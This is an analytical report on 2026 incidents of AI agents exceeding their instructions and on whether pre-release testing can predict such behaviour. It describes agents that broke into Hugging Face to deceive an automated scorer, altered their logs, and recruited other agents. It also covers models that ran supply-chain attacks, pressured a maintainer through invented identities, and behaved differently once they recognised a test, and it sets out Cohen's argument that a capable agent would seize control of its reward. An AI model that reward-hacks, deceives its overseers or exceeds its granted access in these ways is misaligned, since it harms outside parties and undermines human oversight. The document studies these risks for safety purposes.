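2. Within hours of finding one another, the agents worked out how to generate the secret string for any task without breaking into anything.
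3. They had read the research paper on ExploitGym and inferred that an automated scorer would examine the record of their work and reject a string they had obtained in the wrong way.
4. They therefore spent most of their effort on ways to deceive the scorer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to find clues there about how the scorer worked.

The agents broke into another company to try to defeat a check that OpenAI had not switched on. They could have passed by submitting the strings they already had.

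The developers call this kind of behaviour reward hacking, in which a model collects its reward in a way its trainers did not intend. Forlini reports that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from the hardest 22%, which suggests that difficult tasks drove the agents there. OpenAI's training may also have encouraged them, since The Next Web reports that the company found it had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment.

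This makes the attack an unrequested action on a very large scale, since the agents were still trying to pass the test OpenAI had set them. METR's findings also rule out a misunderstanding, because agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, and joined it anyway.

These agents had a goal by the behavioural tests used in the experiments with idle agents. They tried another method when one failed, and they didn't take the easy option of submitting the string. But OpenAI had supplied the goal, or at least the score that defined it. If the agents had been pursuing a purpose of their own, they would presumably have found other uses for the private code and credentials they obtained. One of the main organisers had hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the test, but METR found that it instead seemed to lose interest when other agents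 found no connection. Its record ends soon afterwards, so it may just have run out of computing budget.

Some behaviour on the board is harder to explain as agents maximising the scores their developers assigned them. Agents joined experiments that would probably ruin their own chances, to gain information for the others. One agent acted as a recruiter and pressured agents that had little budget left, or that had already seen the secret string and assumed the scorer would fail them. It told one such agent that it had no score to lose and could save hundreds of others.

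OpenAI includes "agents adopting goals from one another" among the main causes of the incident, according to Engadget. METR's evidence shows how this could happen. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work that originated with a single organising agent. To the agent receiving it, such an assignment was text asking for work, much like a user's request, except that no person had written it. Forlini notes that OpenAI trains its agents to communicate with each other, so their training may have led them to cooperate where OpenAI had not wanted any communication.

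The agents partly chose the board's shared project themselves. No person asked them to find a general method of deceiving the scorer, and some worked on it with no prospect of benefiting. But the project was still close to their assignment, because such a method would have helped agents pass the same test. ROME's mining was less related to its assigned task, though it showed much less sign of persistent effort.

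### How far METR's reading can be trusted

METR's interpretation relies heavily on the agents' written reasoning, which can be incomplete, and these agents were particularly inclined to falsify records. METR found clear signs of altered actions in about 7% of the records it examined. The alterations it saw were small tests, but it might have missed more sophisticated ones. In the cases it saw, the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, not a human reader, and did not seem to be trying to disguise their reasoning. That makes the reasoning more useful as evidence than the record of actions alone.

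The investigation was also limited to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all its evidence came from the last week. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and they continued to break into parts of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. METR's explanation of the attack on Hugging Face may not apply to those events. OpenAI had withdrawn the main model from use, so the team could not run new experiments on it to check whether the agents would have behaved differently with a different prompt or with tasks that were possible to complete.

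Such experiments would be informative because the agents were working in unusual circumstances. They had a hacking test, many tasks that nobody could complete, and in some cases enough computing budget to run for days. Forlini points out that OpenAI's report does not reproduce the prompt, and its wording could have made the agents more or less willing to ignore limits.

When OpenAI replaced its internal software system on 6 July, it erased the agents' old messages, but new agents soon found the same way to communicate. They could not have been following those messages, so either the model had acquired the habit in training or the situation led capable agents to the same idea independently. In both cases, erasing the messages did not remove the cause.

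### The evidence on loss of control

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026), a scoping review, or survey of existing research, defines loss of control as a situation in which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. It focuses on systems that seek power, meaning that they gain resources and resist interference because this helps with almost any goal.

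They examined 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to such a situation. For each study, three of them rated independently whether it measured the property it claimed to measure, whether it covered the whole of that property, and whether its results would hold outside the experiment. They then combined the ratings into a judgement for each property:

| Property | Judgement of the evidence |
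|---|---|
| Strategic deception | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | Weakly plausible |
| Agency | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralisation (pursuing the wrong goal in new circumstances) | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication (copying itself without help) | Speculative |
| Situational awareness (knowledge of itself and its circumstances) | Weakly implausible |

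Uuk and colleagues judge loss of control "weakly plausible" overall, and stress that this describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability. Most of the studies found signs of what they were looking for, but in artificial or narrow settings, and none gave good evidence that its results would hold in the real world. Uuk and colleagues chose the studies partly for their influence, so the set probably leans towards striking positive results, and a fairer sample might have produced an even weaker rating.

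Uuk and colleagues assessed systems from mid-2025 or earlier, so their ratings do not account for the events at OpenAI. Those events are most relevant to reward hacking. The review relied on two studies of reward hacking and noted that nobody had confirmed that it arises under natural conditions. In July 2026, agents reward-hacked their way into a real company's servers during a test. No researcher had set out to provoke this, and the damage occurred outside the test.

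The incident is weaker evidence of a lasting loss of control. OpenAI did not predict what its agents would do and did not notice for days, so for a while it failed both parts of the definition. But Hugging Face shut the agents out within two days, and OpenAI later deactivated the main model. Uuk and colleagues describe other researchers' scale that separates how severe an episode is from how hard it is to end. The attack was serious, but the people involved could end it once they knew about it. ROME's developers have not reported anything irreversible either.

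Uuk and colleagues think realistic experiments on the most dangerous properties may be impossible, because a responsible researcher would not give a model the freedom to do real harm. Accidents can provide the missing evidence, but only if companies let outsiders examine them. METR disclosed that OpenAI could remove non-public information from its report, and that it had weighed the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators when drafting and editing. METR still stood by its conclusions, and it reported that OpenAI had removed nothing important to them except where the report noted it.

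## Whether tests before release can predict unrequested actions

OpenAI tested a model built to work alone for long periods before giving it to staff, but the tests did not reveal how readily the model would work around restrictions. Tests can miss such behaviour partly because people run a model far more often after release than its developer can beforehand.

### The arithmetic of rare actions

Suppose an agent takes some unrequested action, such as deleting a customer's files, in 1 of every 10,000 runs. If the runs are independent and the rate is *p*, the chance that *n* runs contain no case is

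$$P(\text{no case}) = (1-p)^{n}$$

Suppose an agent deletes files without being asked in 1 of every 10,000 runs. A test of 1,000 runs then has about a 90% chance of missing this. If customers go on to run the agent a million times, it will delete files about 100 times.

After a clean test, the developer still does not know *p* and has to work out how high it could be. Setting the chance of a clean test to 5% and solving for *p* gives

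$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 95% confidence, a thousand clean runs therefore show only that the rate is below about 0.3%. A rate just under that would produce nearly 3,000 cases in a million runs. The developer would need about 30,000 clean runs to put the rate below 1 in 10,000.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. In a simulated research task, GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. If Apollo had also run Astra only 100 times, it would have had about an 84% chance of seeing no falsified labels.

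Both formulas assume that runs do not influence one another. The agents that attacked Hugging Face recruited each other, so even many clean tests of isolated agents would not have reliably predicted what hundreds of them did with a shared message board. The formulas also assume that test runs resemble runs in use, and this assumption is often a bigger problem than the small number of tests.

### Extrapolating from the worst cases

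A clean test contains more information than the zero suggests, because a query that got a safe response once might get a dangerous one on the five-hundredth attempt. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used this to forecast failures that had not yet appeared. Their method has five steps:

1. Define a behaviour precisely enough for a program to recognise it, such as giving instructions for making chlorine gas, and collect a set of test queries.
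2. Estimate each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a response to it shows the behaviour. This can mean sampling many responses to the same query, or calculating how likely the model is to produce one particular response.
3. Keep the ten queries with the highest probabilities.
4. Convert each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), and fit a straight line to the scores against log *n*, where 1/*n* is the share of queries that score at least as high.
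5. Extend the line to the number of queries expected after release, and convert the score back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. For many kinds of data, the highest values follow this pattern whatever the rest of the data look like.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the worst 1 in 100 have an elicitation probability of at least 0.1%, and the worst 1 in 1,000 has a probability of 1%. Between these two points, −log *p* falls by a third, from 6.91 to 4.61. If the scores follow a straight line, it falls by a third of its current value each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

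| Number of queries | −log *p* for the worst query | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.91 | 0.1% | Test |
| 1,000 | 4.61 | 1% | Test |
| 10,000 | 3.07 | 4.6% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 2.05 | 12.9% | Forecast |

In this invented example, a developer who had found no query that worked more than one time in 100 would expect users to find one that worked about one time in eight.

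Jones and colleagues used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. They also forecast the chance of at least one harmful response among as many as 500,000 queries. Their largest extrapolation was to about a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000 attempts to obtain dangerous chemical or biological information, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

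Across all the test sizes, only 72% of the forecasts were that close, and the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so these errors averaged less than two percentage points. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that extrapolated from all the queries instead of only the worst ones. Underestimates are the dangerous errors because they give a developer false confidence.

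A second experiment came closer to unrequested actions. Jones and colleagues wrote 100,000 sets of standing instructions that made Claude 3.5 Sonnet an assistant in fields such as sales or medicine. They gave it multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. When none of the tested instructions made the model prefer the bad answer, the forecast of the highest probability of the model giving that answer was off by 14 percentage points on average. The forecast of how many sets of instructions would lead to a bad answer was typically off by a factor of about 11.

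Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a model may act differently with real tools than when it picks an answer in a questionnaire. They varied the number of queries but not the kind, so their results do not cover people who use a model for new purposes.

The length of agent runs is another obstacle. A test of 1,000 queries with 100 responses each requires 100,000 responses, which is feasible for short answers. If each response were a ten-hour agent run, the test would take a million hours of agent time. Stopping early on queries that look harmless would reduce this, but probably not enough for most developers.

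### Simulating a release

Before it released Astra in September 2026, OpenAI tried to estimate how the model would behave in Codex, its programming agent, by replaying work that its own staff had already done:

1. It collected 54,218 past Codex tasks for which it could reconstruct the conversation and the files.
2. It kept each conversation up to the last turn and had Astra produce that turn afresh. It did the same with GPT-5.6 Sol.
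3. Another language model played the part of the tools, and could run code in a copy of the workspace to make its replies realistic.
4. A monitor graded each new turn for misaligned behaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that "a reasonable user would likely not anticipate and strongly object to", and level 4 covers actions that form part of a wider misaligned plan.

| Result | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
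|---|---|---|
| Flags at level 3 or above | 73 (0.135%) | 34 (0.063%) |
| Flags at level 1 or 2 | 19.46% | 13.62% |
| Flags at level 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Reasoning mentioned a possible test | 2.8% | 9.6% |

In one flagged case, a user asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice. Astra extracted a secret credential from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. In another, a user wanted an hourly helper to repair failing code checks. Astra gave the helper every available permission, turned off the requirement to approve each action, and scheduled it. In the second case, Astra's unrequested action created a self-starting agent with more freedom than the user had asked for.

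Astra's rate of serious flags was about 1 in 1,600 tasks, so a test of 1,000 tasks would more likely than not have found none. The monitor raised no level 4 flags. If it can recognise the kind of plan that level 4 describes, such plans occur in fewer than about 1 in 18,000 tasks like these.

The simulation was fairly realistic. A judge model shown a task's original ending and Astra's simulated one mistook the simulated ending for the original 42.6% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. But the monitor judged behaviour largely from the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found elsewhere that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning, so some of the improvement may reflect less revealing reasoning. Replaying one turn is also a weak test of the problem OpenAI had met in July, where every step looked acceptable and only the sequence was objectionable.

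OpenAI treats the result as evidence about its internal use of Astra, not as a direct measure of safety for the public, because the public's tasks differ. The difference may be especially large for Dots, OpenAI's always-on agents, which run on Astra and can start work without a request. The replayed tasks came from Codex, where a person normally starts each turn.

### The AI Security Institute's two results

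The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found its first large set of unrequested actions by accident. In late July 2026 it was measuring how well seven models could break into simulated company networks. On 28 July its security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs.

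| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the maintainers and used several invented identities to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the proposal, it edited its earlier messages to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

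The clean record of the other five models is weak evidence in their favour, because each had about nine runs. A model that misbehaved in 28% of runs would still have a 5% chance of nine clean runs. The runs were also not fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub that later agents found and used.

The test conditions were permissive. AISI had opened internet access so that agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block hacking. It had no live monitoring designed for the evaluation. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the permitted scope, although agents with correct instructions also misbehaved. According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the networks that agents could attack and some that they could not, but included no instructions on how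 they could use the open internet.

AISI then built a test based on these and similar incidents. It gave models hard hacking tasks on which earlier attempts had failed, in an environment where internet access seemed to be available by mistake. Other language models simulated every tool and website, so the models being tested could not reach any real system. The cyber classifiers were off again.

AISI looked for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that other people rely on. A pre-release version of Astra completed such an attack against a target outside the task's scope in 29.2% of its runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. OpenAI's system card, published 25 days before AISI's post, gives a lower figure of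 12% (60 of 499 samples) for Astra on the same evaluation. The two figures may come from different versions of the test or different criteria for counting an attack.

Changing the instructions made a much larger difference than that discrepancy. When AISI stated more explicitly that the internet was out of bounds, Astra's count fell from 60 of 499 to 2 of 500. A single rate for Astra is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the instructions were worded.

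Astra often asked for permission before attacking, while Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. It received an automatic reply to use its best judgement, and sometimes took this as approval even after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic.

OpenAI ran its own test of a similar temptation and got the opposite ranking. It took some of the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the set of hacking exercises behind the Hugging Face attack, and hid a second copy of the secret string in nearby infrastructure outside the assignment. Sol attacked the hidden copy in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning effort, and Astra never did. Sol therefore looked far more dangerous than Astra, the reverse of the other test's result, although both tests used very difficult tasks and ran without cyber safeguards. A developer with only one of these tests would have been confident, and possibly wrong, about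 which model was more likely to exceed its instructions.

### Models that recognise tests

A test can mislead if the model identifies it as a possible test. At its highest reasoning effort, Astra mentioned in 50.6% of Apollo's samples that it might be in an evaluation. Apollo had only three days for its work and concluded that low rates of misbehaviour under these conditions were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

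If a model recognised half of its tests at random and took no unrequested actions in those, the developer could correct for this by doubling the observed rate of such actions. That correction fails if the model is most likely to recognise the tests in which it would otherwise take unrequested actions. The tests might then show no cases at all, and the corrected rate would still be zero. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it.

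Disguising a test is difficult. AISI ran an OpenClaw agent in a sandbox on its research platform and tried to keep the agent from learning where it was. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

A model that suspects it is being tested can also behave worse, because it may see no harm in attacking targets it believes are fake. Astra often considered that AISI's environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly pointed out flaws in it. If Astra attacked only because it knew the targets were fake, the 29.2% figure overstates the danger.

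Anthropic has evidence against relying on that explanation. In one of its hacking exercises, a Mythos 5 agent with accidental access to the internet uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public source of Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. The agent repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Researchers later replayed the episode from various points and edited the evidence to make the environment look more real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 that saw individual pieces of the original evidence were also much more likely to judge them real.

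Anthropic calls it biased reasoning when a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. This weakens the reassuring reading of AISI's simulation, since a model that writes "this is only a test" there may write the same on the real internet. According to the technical report quoted by Willison, AISI could not determine how far the model in its own July incident recognised that its targets were real people.

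### Rare situations and likely reactions

Anthropic's testing before release did not predict its incidents. The company found the first three by searching about 141,000 transcripts of hacking exercises in which Claude might have reached the internet. Those three incidents involved six runs, or about 1 in 23,500. A test of 1,000 randomly chosen exercises would have had about a 96% chance of including none of the six.

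However, when Anthropic rebuilt the circumstances of the PyPI incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. Anthropic had never before tested this rare combination of circumstances, in which the exercise had no solution inside its scope and the model received mixed signals about whether the internet was real.

Running more ordinary tests is therefore an inefficient way for a developer with a limited budget to find such behaviour, whereas ten runs in the right situation would almost certainly have revealed it. It is hard to know which situation to build, and Anthropic expects its tests still have gaps. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, misbehaved in about 30% of runs of similar tests, always after stating that the environment was simulated.

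Limited release to monitored users can expose a model to situations that testers did not think to create. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview a 24-hour alignment review before wider internal use, but the model's most worrying behaviour appeared only during that use, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. The institute concludes that staged release and continued monitoring should matter more than tests before release. Staged release still exposes some people to the agent, however, and Cohen and colleagues argued in 2024 that some agents cannot be tested safely.

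### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

The best evidence that tests can work is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to launch in October 2026. The company shelved the launch in September because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* links the decision to concern that existing safeguards might not be enough for later models.

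Before release, a test found that GPT-6.1 tended to take unrequested actions, and OpenAI cancelled the launch because of it. The case does not show that OpenAI could predict how often the model would have misbehaved in use, because without a release there are no figures to compare with the forecast. It is also weaker evidence that tests can predict such actions if the tests copied that summer's incidents, since OpenAI would already have known about the problem.

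Test results alone do not determine whether a company releases a model. OpenAI knew about AISI's simulated attacks when it released GPT-6 Astra, and relied on classifiers and monitoring to prevent real ones.

Test results also go out of date quickly. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about two weeks before AISI published its tests of the model in December, TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports. AISI had spent five months building a simulated network that it expected no model released in 2026 to break into. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest of which took 5 hours and 18 minutes.

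AISI's mistake was about what a model could do, but that can also affect what it does unasked. A sandbox or login page that stopped one model may not stop its successor, so an unrequested action that was impossible in last year's tests can become possible even if the new model has the same inclinations.

### Predicting occurrence, frequency and kind

Developers can now predict with some confidence that unrequested actions will occur. A single clear case proves that a model is capable of such an action, but no number of runs without one can rule it out. AISI turned incidents involving earlier models into a test, and a newer model repeated the behaviour. Help Net Security reports a case outside simulations, in which an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics, as the country's prime minister confirmed in September 2026. A company that gives a capable agent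 a very hard task, open internet access and few restrictions should expect it to exceed its instructions eventually.

Predicting how often a model will take unrequested actions is much harder. When tests and real use involve the same kinds of task, the method of Jones and colleagues can often predict the rate to within a factor of ten, which may be enough for a company to know whether to expect a handful of cases or thousands. No available method is this accurate when the circumstances change. A few extra words reduced Astra's attacks thirtyfold, and a different model behaved worse in each of two tests of similar temptations. A published rate is therefore best read as the result of one test.

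The specific action is the hardest part to predict. Every method here starts from a behaviour that somebody has already named, so a developer cannot measure the elicitation probability of one that nobody has thought of. The general pattern is fairly predictable, since most of these agents were trying to get past obstacles to finish an assigned task. But before July 2026, AISI did not expect an agent to invent reviewers and use them to pressure a volunteer. After testing Astra, the institute called detecting failures that have not occurred in earlier models "an urgent and open technical question".

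## The 2024 proposal to restrict long-term planning agents

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), published in *Science* two years before AISI's incident, argued that no amount of testing would be enough for long-term planning agents. It called for mandatory reporting and controls on production. The lead author, Michael Cohen, is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and his four co-authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

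CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary from Cohen's research centre at Berkeley, quotes the central demand on long-term planning agents (LTPAs): "Developers should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable LTPAs". The demand also includes strict controls on the resources needed to build them.

### What counts as a long-term planning agent

A long-term planning agent is an algorithm designed to produce plans, and to prefer plan A to plan B when it expects plan A to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon. For example, a program that runs a shop might be able to either sell off its stock at low prices this month or spend the month finding a better supplier. If it chooses the supplier because it expects higher profits over the next ten years, it is planning in this sense.

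The definition does not depend on what starts the agent or who chose its goal. The shop program would qualify even if it waited for its owner to type a request every morning. An OpenClaw agent that wakes itself every half hour only to check an inbox for urgent messages would not qualify, because it isn't comparing plans over years. A rule based on this definition would therefore restrict some agents that only work on request and not cover many that start themselves.

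Cohen discussed the proposal in a podcast interview with the Center for AI Policy, recorded in September 2024. He called reinforcement learning agents with long horizons the central example of long-term planning agents in current research. He said that an agent can meet the definition without being dangerous, and that some long-term planning agents could in theory be "magnificent". He objects that nobody understands how to build one that is both capable and safe.

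### Why a capable agent would secure its reward

The reasoning comes from an earlier paper that Cohen wrote with Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne. As he explained it to the Center for AI Policy, it makes these assumptions about an agent:

1. It forms hypotheses about the world at least as well as a person does, and checks them against what it observes.
2. It gathers information whenever the information is worth more than it costs.
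3. It does not rule out in advance that interfering with the signal that delivers its reward would bring a high reward.
4. It can experiment with that signal without great expense.
5. Some course of action open to it would succeed in taking control away from people.

An agent like this would probably take control and set its reward to the maximum. After that, only an interruption could lower its reward. It could always use more energy and resources to make an interruption slightly less likely, but never impossible. Cohen considers human extinction a likely side effect. The agent's possible methods include taking over human infrastructure and creating other agents to act on its behalf, according to *Agentic AI is changing the rules faster than policymakers can write them*, Fourie's newspaper article about the *Science* paper.

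A simple calculation shows why the proposal is limited to agents that are both long-term and highly capable. Suppose an agent earns 0.8 points a day by doing its job, and would earn 1 point a day if it controlled the scoring. Taking control requires 100 days of preparation without any points, and a failed attempt means no points ever again. If the agent cares about the next *T* days and its attempt would succeed with probability *q*, taking control earns more on average when

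$$q\,(T - 100) > 0.8\,T$$

At a 90% chance of success, this is true only if *T* is more than 900 days, and at 80% or less it is never true. An agent that cares only about this month, or that would probably fail, does better by doing its job.

The third assumption is the most open to dispute. Cohen thinks it is less plausible for people, many of whom would refuse to enter a machine that gave them any experience they liked. He expects reinforcement learning agents to differ because training pushes them toward whatever raises their reward. But training may produce an agent that does not care about reward. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues describe goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a different goal that happened to match the reward during training. The argument about reward would not apply directly to such a system, although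 they argue that staying in operation and gaining power would help it with almost any goal.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 partly support the argument. They were trying to deceive the automated scorer that judged them, but only to pass one test. This fits the first half of the argument, about interfering with the reward, much better than the second, about permanently preventing people from intervening.

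Cohen complained in the interview that many academics avoid the argument by calling it speculation or saying they worry more about some other risk. Neither reply shows that a premise is false. The charge of speculation is partly fair for the fifth assumption, since nobody has built an agent that could take over a country's infrastructure and keep it. Cohen and his co-authors want the rule to take effect before anyone builds one.

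### The testing dilemma

To find out whether an agent would escape human control, testers have to give it an opportunity to escape. A dangerous agent may take a real opportunity, but it may recognise a fake one as a test and behave well until its developers release it. Cohen and colleagues conclude that governments need to prepare for AI systems that nobody can test safely.

The value of a fake test depends on how often a dangerous agent sees through it. Let *π* be the probability, before the test, that an agent is dangerous, and let *r* be the probability that a dangerous agent recognises the test and behaves. Suppose that safe agents always pass and that dangerous agents fail whenever they don't recognise the test. The probability that an agent is dangerous after it passes is then

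$$P(\text{dangerous} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + 1 - \pi}$$

If *π* is 10% and *r* is also 10%, a pass lowers the probability of danger to about 1.1%. If *r* is 99%, a pass lowers it only to 9.9%, so the developer learns almost nothing. Repeating the test doesn't help if the agent recognises it every time.

Cohen told the Center for AI Policy that building better fakes would work for testers only for a while. Researchers might publish hundreds of papers over several years showing that a method works on the most advanced agents of the day. None of that evidence would apply to the first agent able to recognise the method, and the developers might not notice the change.

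So the dilemma does not hold for systems too weak to recognise a test, and Cohen does not claim that it does. Developers can learn a lot by testing these systems, but it is hard to predict from the results how a stronger system will behave. An intermediate system could recognise a test but could not take control even if it tried. Testers can safely give it a real opportunity to misbehave on a small scale, but good behaviour would be weak evidence of what a more capable version would do with a larger opportunity.

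GPT-6 Astra may have reached this intermediate stage, since it often mentioned that it might be in a test. But it sometimes attacked targets it thought might be simulated, whereas the dilemma predicts that an agent that wants to be released will behave well when it suspects a test. A later model might still use this awareness of tests to hide what it would do once released.

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI and AISI acted against real targets during evaluations, which showed the risk of giving an agent a real opportunity. Hugging Face shut OpenAI's agents out. The kind of agent Cohen and his co-authors describe could prevent this, so its testers would not get a second attempt.

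The dilemma applies only to passed tests, and only when the agent can recognise what it is being asked to prove. Developers can still learn from a failed test that something is wrong, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after one.

Another reply is to have AI systems supervise one another, with each system only slightly weaker than the one it watches, so that people never have to judge systems far more capable than they are. Cohen rejects this for reinforcement learning agents. He argues that an agent able to seize control of the rewards could set every supervisor's reward to the maximum, which is more than humans can offer. The supervisors could collude just by doing nothing. He thinks the same arrangement would be much safer with systems that purely imitate people, since it would resemble an ordinary human organisation.

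### From the dilemma to a ban

A developer seeking permission to build a capable long-term planning agent would need evidence that it was safe, such as a safety case. According to Cohen, tests cannot supply this evidence, and there is no adequate theory to replace them. He told the Center for AI Policy that researchers lack even a roadmap for building an agent that could thwart human control but wouldn't. An authority that took this view would have to refuse every application, so a ban would have the same result as pre-approval and require less administrative work.

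The ban is meant to be temporary. Cohen wants governments to relax it once better theory allows them to be confident that particular designs are safe. Until then, the scheme would have four parts:

1. Developers would have to report to the authorities. The purpose of the duty is to prevent unlawful development, so a report would be of most use before training starts, while a regulator can still stop it.
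2. Governments would control the resources needed to build dangerous agents. Cohen's examples in the interview are computing power and the hardware that provides it.
3. Regulators would judge whether an agent is "sufficiently capable" from how it was made. They would list the abilities an agent would need to escape control, estimate the resources and training that could produce those abilities, and forbid long-term planning agents above that level.
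4. National regulators would enforce the ban at home. For development abroad, Cohen suggested that the United States could either restrict other countries' access to the necessary resources or sign treaties with them and verify compliance.

Cohen also named two smaller steps governments could take if a ban proved politically impossible. They could limit exports of the relevant hardware to countries with which a reliable agreement is unlikely, and require large companies to be more open about their safety tests.

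The third part avoids the testing dilemma because a regulator can act on an ability without having observed it. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (Osogami, 2025) quotes the rule from the *Science* paper, under which a system counts as "dangerously capable" if its developers used "enough resources to potentially exhibit those dangerous capabilities". The word "potentially" puts the burden on the developer, since an agent that turned out to be harmless would still be illegal if its training was large enough to have made it dangerous.

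Cohen accepts that the restriction would stop some useful and safe systems. He said that research could narrow the rule over time, but he doubted that anyone could define the dangerous agents precisely and did not think governments could safely wait for such a definition. His argument will be more persuasive to someone who gives the catastrophe a one-in-ten chance, and so accepts many mistaken refusals, than to someone who regards it as fantasy and sees only the loss of useful systems. Bengio and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle, under which people should not run experiments that might be catastrophic while the likelihood is unknown.

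The rule is also hard to apply because, as Osogami notes, the paper does not specify what resources would be sufficient, and training computation is the only specific criterion it suggests. Asked about such a measure in the interview, Cohen called it crude and guessed that the level below which a system poses no real risk might be 10 to the "20 something" FLOP, or maybe 10 to the "30 something". Osogami puts the training of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from 2024, at about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A limit of 10²⁵ would have covered that model if it counted as a long-term planning agent, while a limit of 10³⁰ would have allowed one trained with about 25,000 times as much computation.

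### Whether the rule covers language models that plan while they run

Cohen's proposal was about what developers might build next. He did not present the language models of 2024 as agents that could escape control. He told the Center for AI Policy that training on human feedback technically made them reinforcement learners, "just not very strong ones". Most of their strength came from imitating human text.

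He would exempt systems that only imitate people. An imitator may need enormous intelligence to predict the next sentence of someone's essay, but the essay it produces is no better at achieving a goal than one the person would have written. He conceded that a developer might retrain the system to use that hidden intelligence for another purpose. By his own classification, models trained on human feedback, including most commercial chatbots, would not be exempt.

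The harder case is an agent that gets its planning ability from a scaffold. Suppose a developer has an existing language model draft 100 ten-year strategies for a company, score each by expected profit and carry out the best. Nobody trained the model over a ten-year period, or even to run a company. But the definition concerns only how an algorithm chooses between plans, regardless of how it learned to choose. The model and scaffold together fit the definition fairly well, since the developer designed them to prefer whichever plan scores best over ten years.

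It is less clear who would be breaking the law. The company that trained the model may have designed it only to answer questions, while the person who wrote the scaffold may have used almost no computation. It is also unclear what counts as a "long" horizon. OpenAI's agents worked for days on their hacking tests, which is long for a computer program but short compared with a business plan. A regulator could reasonably decide that this was or wasn't long, so the ban might not have applied to the agents behind the most serious incident of 2026.

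Even if such an agent meets the definition, a limit on training computation may not cover it. Osogami points out that much of the reasoning ability of recent agents comes from computation they use while running, such as when they search through many possible sequences of steps. Drafting 10,000 strategies instead of 100 would take roughly 100 times as much computation and might produce a better plan, but it would not change the amount used in training. Some agents also save the results of their searches and retrain on them, which makes it hard to say where training ends.

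Cohen's description in the interview meets part of this objection because it would include computation at run time. He spoke of forbidding people to *run* algorithms that produce arbitrarily competent plans, if the computation involved is enough that nobody can rule out an escape. Such a ban would be much harder to enforce, because a regulator would have to monitor what thousands of users do with a model after release, as well as a few large training runs. Osogami instead proposes to regulate agents by how long they act without human approval.

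### Safer designs from Cohen and Bengio

Michael Cohen's profile at LawZero, an AI safety organisation he advises, describes most of his research as a search for agents that violate the assumptions behind the argument about reward. If he finds a practical one, it could show governments where to relax the ban.

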